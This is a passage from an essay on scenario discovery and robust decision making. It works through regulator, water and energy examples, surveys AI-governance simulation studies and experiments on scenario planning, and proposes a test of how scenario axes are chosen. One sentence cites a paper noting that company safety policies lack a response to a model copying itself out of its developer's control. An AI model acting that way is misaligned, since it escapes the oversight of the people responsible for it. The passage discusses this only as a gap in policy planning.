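|---|---|---|---|---|
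| No limits | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| After the opening cut | 90 | 20 | 100% | 22% |
| Frequent releases, many companies | 25 | 16 | 80% | 64% |
| After one more cut | 22 | 15 | 75% | 68% |

The last cut raises density by four percentage points and lowers coverage by five. PRIM would have rejected a cut that removed three futures, two of them failures, because density would have fallen just below 64 per cent.

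Where to stop narrowing the conditions depends on how the regulator will use them. A regulator who wants a list of conditions to watch should accept lower density to avoid missing failures, while one who must justify paying for extra inspectors under those conditions needs higher density. In both cases, the axes are the frequency of releases and the number of companies. Staff turnover is not an axis, although a workshop of people who manage inspectors might well have voted for it.

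### A water plan with one weak corner

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water in Southern California and must by law plan decades ahead. Its 2005 plan aimed to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent by 2025, but did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

Lempert writes that stakeholder workshops helped define the goals and list the uncertainties. This part of the process resembled GO-Science's. The analysts then simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 futures, each with its own sequence of daily weather, and varied six inputs. They counted any future with a water shortage as a failure.

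Three of the six inputs were enough to describe the failures. The plan ran short when precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of precipitation that the agency could capture as groundwater fell by at least 3 per cent, and the recycling programme missed its target. The team called this combination "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling". If any of the three conditions was absent, the plan should do reasonably well.

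Growth in demand for water was among the inputs that dropped out, and apparently so was the supply of imported water. Both are obvious worries for a water agency in a dry region, and a vote might easily have made either one an axis. Over the ranges the team tested, knowing about demand added little to a prediction of where this plan would fail, but that doesn't show that demand never matters.

The team also produced only two scenarios, the bad combination and "Favorable Conditions", which covered everything else. A full grid of the three conditions would have had eight boxes, and the agency could have treated seven of them alike.

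The team considered probabilities last. It compared the plan with three alternatives that added water-saving measures, more groundwater replenishment or both. The additions prevented shortages in the bad scenario but wasted money in the favourable one. Weighing these costs, the team found that extra water-saving measures were worth buying if the bad scenario had more than a 25 per cent chance. A map of disagreements lacks this kind of threshold. The estimated chance, based on climate models and the judgement of staff and stakeholders, was about 30 per cent. Because this was so close to the threshold, the team helped the agency design plans that made later investments depend on what it observed.

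### How far to trust a box

Lempert's other American example shows the trade-off with real numbers. The analysts used a model of the energy system to ask when it would be very costly for the United States to meet a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations. They ran all 384 combinations of good and poor progress in eight groups of technologies. PRIM offered three boxes:

| Poor progress in | Coverage | Density |
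|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 100% | 40% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 81% | 65% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 58% | 94% |

Wind, solar and nuclear power appear in none of the boxes, although people argue about these technologies most. Because the team ran every combination, the three boxes hold 192, 96 and 48 futures. Judging by the percentages, costs were high in about 77 of the 384 futures. Lempert summarises the middle box by saying that without progress in carbon capture and transport, the target could be unacceptably costly whatever the other technologies do. This slightly overstates the result, since costs stayed below the threshold in about a third of the futures in that box.

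A box can also reflect chance patterns in the sample. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the analysis in Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper on the original data. The data contain 882 futures, 89 of them of interest, with nine uncertain inputs about energy. PRIM's final box had a density of 100 per cent, but it limited six inputs and covered only half of the futures of interest. A larger box limited four inputs, with 75 per cent coverage and 77 per cent density. A significance test suggested that one of the four limits, on the cost of a biofuel, could easily be due to chance. Removing it added eight futures, one of them of interest, and left a simpler box with three limits, 76 per cent coverage and 72 per cent density.

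The tutorial also reruns the search on ten random resamples of the data. The three remaining inputs appeared every time, and two inputs about the oil market never did. But the biofuel cost appeared nine times out of ten, so the two checks give different results for it. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a conference presentation, lists PRIM's tendency to fit chance patterns as a drawback, and proposes running the algorithm separately on every combination of the important inputs and comparing the boxes.

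These tests all concern how well a box fits the simulated failures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) instead examines how useful such scenarios are to decision makers.

### A different plan gives different axes

The toy model from the sensitivity analysis shows how much the axes depend on the plan. In that model, the years to some AI threshold equal the gap divided by the yearly growth. Suppose the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6 and growth anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25, with all values equally likely.

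A government's safety programme takes three years to set up and fails if AI reaches the threshold sooner, which happens in about 27 per cent of futures. A box with a single limit, a gap below 3, has 81 per cent coverage and 87 per cent density. Adding a limit on growth would raise density to 100 per cent but cut coverage to 52 per cent, so the government could reasonably use the gap as its only axis.

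If a simpler programme takes two years, it fails in only 3.5 per cent of futures. All the failures have a gap below 2.5 and growth above 1. A box that limits only the gap has a density of 28 per cent, and adding the limit on growth raises this to 50 per cent while still containing every failure. Growth is now an axis, although the model and the ranges have not changed. Ranking the inputs by output variance would give the same result for both programmes.

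The two-year case also shows a weakness of PRIM, which draws only rectangular boxes. The failures fill a triangle, because a slightly larger gap is dangerous only if growth is faster, so half of the best box is safe. Analysts have tried rotating the data before running PRIM, which produces axes that combine several inputs. The combined axis would be easy to explain here, since it is close to the number of years until the threshold, but in a larger model a minister might not understand it.

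### What exists for AI policy

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a full RDM study of an AI policy, though there are partial versions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) names water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where RAND uses the method. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post that proposes building the necessary software, says its writer knows of nobody doing this for AI governance.

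*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) uses the most computation. It simulates four ways of governing AI agents in three invented healthcare organisations, running each of the 12 pairings 1,000 times and tracking seven performance indicators over six months. The researchers assigned the probabilities of the random events in each run, so the comparison shows which arrangement does best if those probabilities are right. An RDM study would vary the probabilities to find where the best arrangement fails. The researchers call their results projections, because no data from real deployments exist yet.

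*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes an agent-based model, which simulates separate actors and the effects of their choices. Six AI providers, an evaluator, a media organisation, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers interact month by month, and language models can play the organisations. The designers use the model to generate hypotheses, and they warn that some of its results, such as the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction, are partly built into its structure.

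*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) comes closest to RDM's logic, though it uses no simulation. It treats everything a university has published about governing AI as a fixed plan, then raises the capability of AI step by step until the documents no longer give a complete response. Explicit rules define failure, and another researcher can check each verdict against the text. But because the method follows lines of escalation that its designers chose in advance, it can find the point on each line where a policy fails but would probably miss a failure that requires two moderate changes at once.

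RAND has also explored AGI crises with people instead of computers. Girven reports 52 sessions of a tabletop exercise, each based on one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 hours of play. Players can invent responses that no programmer thought of, but about six sessions per scenario is far too few to work out which combination of conditions makes a plan fail.

Other work recommends simulation but does not run any. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls simulation and modelling useful for anticipating the effects of AI, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines a policy laboratory that would look for conditions under which rules increase the harm they were meant to reduce, which amounts to scenario discovery. An earlier forum post, *Rebooting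 AI governance*, proposed applying this family of methods to AI.

Some papers use the vocabulary of robust decision making without its method. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) discusses regulating under deep uncertainty and concludes that regulators need to be able to act early and adjust quickly. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that robust governance can't depend on one forecast of progress to 2030. Both conclusions are sensible, but neither shows which uncertainties would make a particular plan fail.

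*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) refers to RDM as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts. The paper argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and others would coordinate if prevention failed. It proposes an institution rather than a simulation. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for these scenarios in a standard form, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

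An independent panel would choose the scenarios for this registry, and therefore their axes. Like a workshop, the panel could overlook the conditions that matter most. It could reduce that risk with scenario discovery, by simulating the filed plans together and adding scenarios for the combinations of conditions in which they fail.

### What an AI application would need

Of the missing pieces, a simulation that the parties accept would take longest to build. The water agency already had planning models, and nobody seriously disputes that less rain means less water. The best-known models of AI progress calculate when capabilities will arrive. Davidson's and Kwa's have no input for a deliberate slowdown, so they can't test a policy that works by causing one. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams stress-test the influential models, which would at least show where the models'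 conclusions depend on one camp's assumptions.

Models with more inputs need many more runs. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, report a rule of thumb that the number of runs, raised to the power of one divided by the number of inputs, should be at least 1.5 to 3. The result is roughly how many values of each input a full grid of that size could include. The water study's 200 runs and six inputs give 2.4. A model with 33 inputs, like the AI Futures Project's, would need about 650,000 runs to reach 1.5 and 8.6 billion to reach 2. Kwa's model, with eight inputs, would reach 2 with 256 runs. Analysts who want to search for failures therefore have a strong reason to begin with a small model or to fix most of a large model's inputs.

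Stated plans are less scarce. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards. These could go into a simulation fairly directly, but they mostly cover one company's decisions about its own models. According to Mengesha, for example, the policies have no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Anthropic has proposed that a company could relax its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them, so a simulation of one company's plan has to include its rivals. Companies may not want to say more because, as Mengesha points out, vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

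Failure is harder to define for AI policy than for a water agency. Existential catastrophe is a poor measure because a simulation would have to include steps that FRI's camps dispute, such as whether humanity recovers from severe harm. A team could instead choose a failure more directly tied to the plan, such as a regulator's tests taking longer than the interval between new models. People who disagree about extinction could agree on whether that had happened, but the analysis would not show whether it leads to disaster.

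The parties don't have to agree on one measure of success. Lempert describes an RDM study of natural gas in Israel, where ministers in a coalition government had very different priorities. The analysts scored each strategy separately on cost, greenhouse gas emissions, land use and unmet demand, and looked for the conditions that would make it fail on any of them. They later compared four improved strategies and found that a single uncertainty, the cost of imported gas relative to domestic gas, explained most of the difference in performance. Lempert thinks the analysis helped the ministers discuss a contentious issue, though he is reporting on his own institution's work. An AI study could likewise keep separate measures for safety, economic growth and the concentration of power.

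RDM also relies on signposts to show when a plan should adapt. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that when everyone has an incentive to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. It also points out that if several think tanks adapt the same base model, they may all overlook the same failure.

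### Sampling from rival camps

Scenario discovery can still work when experts dispute the inputs, because the search for failures needs a range for each input, not agreed probabilities. A team could ask each camp for the lowest and highest values it considers possible, then sample between the lowest and highest values anyone named. Once PRIM has found a box, the team can ask each camp how likely the inputs are to fall inside it.

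In the regulator's case, suppose extra inspectors are worth hiring if frequent releases and many companies have more than a 10 per cent chance of occurring together. If the worried camp says 40 per cent and the sceptics say 15, the regulator should hire the inspectors whichever camp is right. If the sceptics say 2 per cent, the decision depends on which camp is right, so the dispute is a crux worth paying to investigate. This combines the two approaches to choosing axes, since the simulation identifies the conditions that matter and the panel shows which of them people dispute.

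The camps' ranges still influence the box. In the regulator's box, the plan fails in 64 per cent of futures. Suppose it fails in 90 per cent of those with high staff turnover and 38 per cent of those with low turnover, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. If the sceptics think high turnover is possible but rare, and the team samples it a quarter of the time, the box's density falls to 51 per cent. The share of simulated futures in which the plan fails also depends on the sampling, so it isn't a probability. The team would have to say so prominently, because readers will treat "20 failures in 100" as a 20 per cent risk.

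Mixing the camps' values also creates futures that nobody believes in. Some are impossible, like the ones Davidson had to redraw. Others are possible but unpopular, such as concentrated AI capabilities without an intelligence explosion. The team needs a reason for each combination it removes. If it removes combinations just because they look odd, it will repeat the elimination that left GO-Science's 2023 scenarios without a safe, open future.

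The choice of model can also be a sampled input. If nearly all the failures come from one camp's model, the dispute over equations is an axis, and the scenarios should explain what each camp believes about the world.

Sampling cannot reveal a failure whose cause is missing from every model. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies in which none of those that used simulation considered surprises. In 1972, Shell's managers could have sampled a wide range of growth rates for oil demand and still missed the embargo, unless someone had included a supply interruption among the inputs. Widening each range beyond what any camp considers possible takes little effort and helps guard against shared mistakes about numbers. To catch missing causes, the team still depends on whoever lists the uncertainties, so it has good reason to draw that list from several sources, including the experts' cruxes.

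## Experiments that compare ways of choosing scenarios

The nearest experiments don't show whether experts' cruxes are a better source of axes than a workshop vote. In AI, McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from expert interviews with popular questions from forecasting platforms, but included none from a workshop. The nearest experiments on scenarios, which concern subjects such as freight and fisheries, didn't compare these two sources either. The researchers measured whether scenarios change decisions, which scenarios people prefer, how wide a range a set of scenarios covers, or whether later events fall within that range.

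Experiments of any kind are scarce in this field. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues note in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) that few of the 23 scenario methods have been tested for effectiveness. Some management scholars object that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes real strategy. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that case studies can show how a change unfolds, while experiments isolate one of its causes. They cite a study of why successful firms are slow to change course. Its researchers began with company archives, then gave two groups the same task, telling one that the company had done well and the other that it had done badly. A test of axes could similarly change the axes and keep everything else identical.

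### Whether scenarios change decisions

The most detailed evidence from working professionals comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, using scenarios they had built from axes in the standard way. The participants were mostly executives and government planners. The researchers randomly assigned 10 to 15 of them to each scenario, while balancing the types of employer. In the first two workshops, participants judged investments such as highways and ports over a 30-year horizon before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and again after hearing about the others.

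Experts' judgements of investments moved towards whatever suited the scenario they had considered. At an ocean port, 288 of 404 judgements changed after one scenario. Of all the changed judgements, 47 per cent became more favourable and 53 per cent less favourable. Where the group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent became more favourable. Where the group had voted it wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgements about half as often as the average.

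This matters for the choice of axes because it suggests that the futures in a set influence the resulting advice. Officials who never read about a future with open and safe AI models have less reason to favour policies that would be useful in it. But the effect is probably smaller than the percentages suggest, because the experts whose judgements changed had also voted on whether each investment was useful or wasteful.

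Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results about confidence. According to Phadnis and colleagues, Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students widened their forecast ranges after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates in a 1996 experiment became more confident. The transport experts showed neither effect. At the port, their average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it, although most individual judgements had changed.

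Schoemaker had explained his result by the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts. For example, a vivid story in which an AI model leaks and a government then closes the laboratory can seem more probable than the claim that a government will close a laboratory. On that account, stories make extreme outcomes feel more likely, so people widen their ranges. Derbyshire and colleagues report that neither the transport experiments nor a similar experiment of their own reproduced this effect.

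The third workshop tested flexibility. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways of funding each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. They chose specific projects 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent of the time afterwards.

None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. A day of discussion with other transport experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The significance tests in the third workshop treat 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Since each workshop used the same four scenarios, the results can't show whether different axes would have produced better advice.

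In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) compared scenario planning with traditional strategic planning tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than the traditional tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the difference in decision quality could partly reflect how satisfying the method was to use.

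A laboratory game gives a more objective measure. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players could succeed only by changing strategy partway through, and those who analysed several scenarios adapted more readily. The scenarios worked indirectly, by strengthening players' belief in a new strategy, and the effect depended on how well the players had been doing. Because the game rewarded switching, a method that simply encouraged people to switch would also have scored well, but it could do harm where the existing strategy was sound.

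### Robust choices and good choices

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend how to manage a fishery, given several goals and an uncertain future. According to the Center for Climate Systems Research's description of the project, one version of the tool gave best-estimate probabilities and the other gave alternative scenarios.

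The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios more often picked robust strategies, those that performed well across the full range of uncertainties. They apparently did so because they paid more attention to the worst cases. CRED, a Columbia University centre that studies environmental decisions, had expected scenarios to help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options, so the result only partly fits the reasoning behind the project.

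A robust choice is better only if there is reason to distrust the forecast. Suppose a low fishing limit is worth 6 points whatever happens, and a high limit is worth 10 if the fish stock is healthy and 0 if it is weak. If the chance of a weak stock is 10 per cent, the high limit is worth 9 on average, so choosing the low limit gives up 3 points for safety. The low limit is better on average only if the chance of a weak stock is above 40 per cent. Scenarios would therefore do better than the forecast if choices were scored on robustness, but worse if they were scored on average payoff and the forecast was sound. The case for scoring robustness is stronger in AI policy, where informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ a hundredfold, but a team should still state its measure before it declares a winner.

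### Which scenarios people prefer

In two experiments, Parker and colleagues tested how users reacted to boxes from scenario discovery. Some boxes came from rotated data, which merges several inputs into one axis. Users liked the resulting gains in accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the merged inputs were similar in kind. They would probably accept an axis that combined the number of AI companies with the frequency of new models, since both describe the pace of releases. An axis that combined the frequency of releases with staff turnover among inspectors might describe the cases where a policy fails more accurately but still confuse a minister.

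In interviews comparing simulated scenarios with traditional qualitative ones, experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the simulated scenarios held more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them. This suggests that the two kinds suit different stages, so a team could start with qualitative scenarios from a workshop to define the problem, then use simulation when it has plans to compare.

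These are opinions about usefulness, and people can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. Lempert, who helped develop scenario discovery, co-authored both this study and the fisheries experiment, so results from an unconnected team would add a lot.

### How widely a set spreads

Other researchers judge the scenarios without involving any users, usually by how much the scenarios in a set differ from one another. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, start from morphological analysis, which can leave thousands of plausible combinations. Their software picks a small set that is as diverse as possible. It also allows for stakeholders disagreeing about what counts as a large difference. CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research, and its partners have used the software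 in scenarios on food security and livelihoods.

Published sets don't always do well on this measure. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) applied a similar method to the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios and found that they were not maximally diverse. But *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) scored six major global sets and found relatively good diversity. It also found a trade-off between covering more of the possible futures and avoiding scenarios that repeat one another.

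The scores that GO-Science gave its five 2023 scenarios show how diversity can mislead. A simple way to measure the distance between two scenarios is to add up the differences between their scores on the five axes. For example, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI 'Wild West'" differ by 0 on access, 1 on safety, 2 on capability, 1 on cooperation and 1 on use, so the distance between them is 5. The second row of the table adds an invented sixth scenario, which scores 5 for open access, 5 for safety and 3 on the other three axes.

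| Set | Average distance | Closest pair | Distance from the open, safe future to the nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science's five | 8.8 | 5 | 4 |
| With the sixth added | 8.4 | 4 | 0 |

Adding the sixth scenario fills the gap that could lead a civil servant to blame openness for unsafe AI, but it lowers both measures of spread. They fall because the new scenario sits near the middle on three axes, so its average distance from the others is smaller than their average distance from one another. Average distance also doesn't capture links between axes. Five scenarios could reach the highest possible average, 12, even if every open future in the set were unsafe and every closed one safe.

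A diverse set of scenarios can also miss a plan's weak point, and a set chosen only to expose weak points can include several versions of the same failure. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore selected for both diversity and vulnerability in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*. They tried the method on plans for climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding the criteria one at a time to see how each changed the selection. This makes the selection easy to trace, but it does not establish that planners using the combined set would build better infrastructure.

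*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of ways to build a scenario set. It compares the researchers' own optimisation method with scenario matrices (the family that includes the two-by-two grid), standard archetypes and clustering. The researchers used all four methods to summarise the same simulation, Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. In this model, sharply divided neighbourhoods can form even when everyone would accept a mixed one. The optimised sets could be more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than the others.

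That is weaker support than it sounds, because Steinmann and colleagues designed their method to do well on those three criteria. The comparison also tests how well each method summarises a known model, whereas a workshop on AI has no agreed model to summarise. Such checks are still useful, and Steinmann (2024) notes that there is little work on evaluating scenarios after they are generated.

### Scenarios made by machine

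Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program, Polyscene, that searches for every sequence of events the analyst's rules allow. The analyst lists the possible events, the actors who can cause them and what each actor wants. The analyst also names the drivers (the axes), the organisation's concerns and the future it already expects, and limits the number of events. Polyscene then discards sequences that fail the planners' usual tests and returns one scenario for each combination of outcomes on the drivers.

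A simplified version of Shell's 1972 problem illustrates the tests. Its two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the Middle East goes to war.

- War, followed by American supplies to an ally and then an oil embargo, passes every test.
- War and American supplies without an embargo fail for relevance, because the United States can still buy as much oil as before.
- An embargo that continues after the cartel splits fails for consistency, because the rules say that only a united cartel can maintain one.
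- A united cartel in a peaceful region fails because it is the future the company already expected.

In one historical test of Polyscene, the researchers used records of relations among six countries up to 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not go to war, which gives 32,768 combinations. Polyscene returned eight scenarios, in which five of the pairs went to war at least once. Those five included the pairs in all three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years.

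Five of the 15 pairs chosen at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time, so the result is better than chance. A list of the five most hostile pairs from someone who followed the news in 2020 would be a harder baseline to beat, but the headline results do not include one. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published after the wars, so hindsight could have influenced the choice of countries and the rules for events, even though the starting data came from 2021.

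The shipping scenarios covered four trade routes, with a set of three outcomes for each, such as a closed route, diverted ships or both. The Suez Canal set included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but did not include the production stops of January 2024. Two yes-or-no facts can depart from normal in only three ways, so a set that contains all three will include any disruption of those two kinds.

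Judging scenarios by accuracy is difficult because a set that put all 15 pairs of countries at war would also have contained every real war, but would have been useless to a planner. A score that counts hits therefore has to penalize breadth, which is why forecasters have to attach probabilities to their claims. Polyscene deliberately doesn't rank its futures by likelihood, so that familiar ones have no advantage.

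Polyscene's main limitation for AI scenarios is that the analyst still supplies the drivers. The program finds which ends of the axes can occur together and how. Since it could use either a crux-based list of drivers or a workshop's list, it would be a convenient way to vary the axes while holding the storytelling constant.

Ross and Ross let their simulated energy panel choose the factors, which gave over 14 million combinations. To find the consistent ones, they used cross-impact balance, which adds up the panel's scores, from −3 to +3, for how the factors affect one another. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total score from the other factors.

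Suppose high public acceptance adds 2 to the score for fast expansion of the electricity grid and subtracts 2 from the score for slow expansion, while high interest rates subtract 1 from fast and add 1 to slow. If both are high, fast expansion scores 1 and slow expansion scores −1, so a scenario that combines them with slow expansion is inconsistent.

Ross and Ross measured robustness by adding random errors to the simulated panel's scores and counting how often a scenario remained consistent. This tests the effect of small random errors in the panel's scores, but not of a mistake its members share. Simulated stakeholders also chose the preferred path, so user acceptance came from the model too.

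Simulations are easy to repeat, so a team could run simulated workshops and simulated crux interviews 20 times each and see which procedure gives more stable axes, though a procedure could also give poor axes consistently.

### A fair test for AI

A useful test would measure decisions, acceptance, spread and accuracy separately, using the same decision-makers for both kinds of axes. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* recommends treating a scenario set like an experiment, with a stated purpose, alternatives that differ in one or a few factors, and counterparts to control, randomisation and replication. The same approach could be applied to AI axes.

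1. **Fix the decision.** Planners at a regulator divide 100 points among ten possible policies, such as hiring inspectors or subsidising computing power, before they see any scenarios.
2. **Build several sets of each kind.** The organisers split one pool of AI experts at random into ten panels. Five panels follow the GO-Science workshop method, and five name cruxes and score them with forecasts. With only one panel of each kind, a difference could come from who was in the room. The panels need equal hours as well, since FRI's adversarial collaboration took about 17 times as long as a pair of workshops.
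3. **Hide the method.** The same writers turn every pair of axes into four scenarios of equal length without knowing where the axes came from. Otherwise the planners might be responding to better prose.
4. **Show every planner both kinds.** Half the planners read a crux-based set first and half a workshop set, and everyone divides the points again after each. Nobody can unread the first set, so the cleanest comparison is between the two halves before they switch. A separate group reads a plain briefing of the same length, to show what scenarios add.
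5. **Rate the decisions blind.** Judges who don't know which set a planner read score each division of points in futures that neither kind of panel wrote. The score is regret, the difference between how well the chosen policies would do in a future and how well the best available choice would have done. The planners separately rate how clear and relevant they found each set.
6. **Score the signposts later.** Each panel names observable events due within two years that would show which end of its axes is approaching. The organisers pool all the events, and the planners forecast every one before and after their first set. Pooling stops a panel from looking good by naming easy events.

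The test would need roughly 170 planners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 50 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of the other chose a flexible policy. That gap is about as large as the shift in the third transport workshop. If the planners discussed the scenarios together, their answers would influence one another and the test would need more of them. Students would be easier to recruit, but Phadnis and colleagues warn that results from students may not carry over to senior executives.

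The organisers should also decide in advance what they will conclude if the measures give conflicting results. Crux-based axes might improve forecasts of the signposts without reducing regret, because the planners would choose the same policies at either end of an axis. They would then be the better choice for a team that monitors AI, but would not be worth the effort for one that has to pick a policy this year. Workshop axes might get higher ratings for clarity but leave planners worse prepared.

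Results on decisions, spread and acceptance could arrive within weeks, but the forecasts would take up to two years to score. Two years should be long enough for some axes to fail, since GO-Science had to replace the low end of its 2023 capability axis within three years.
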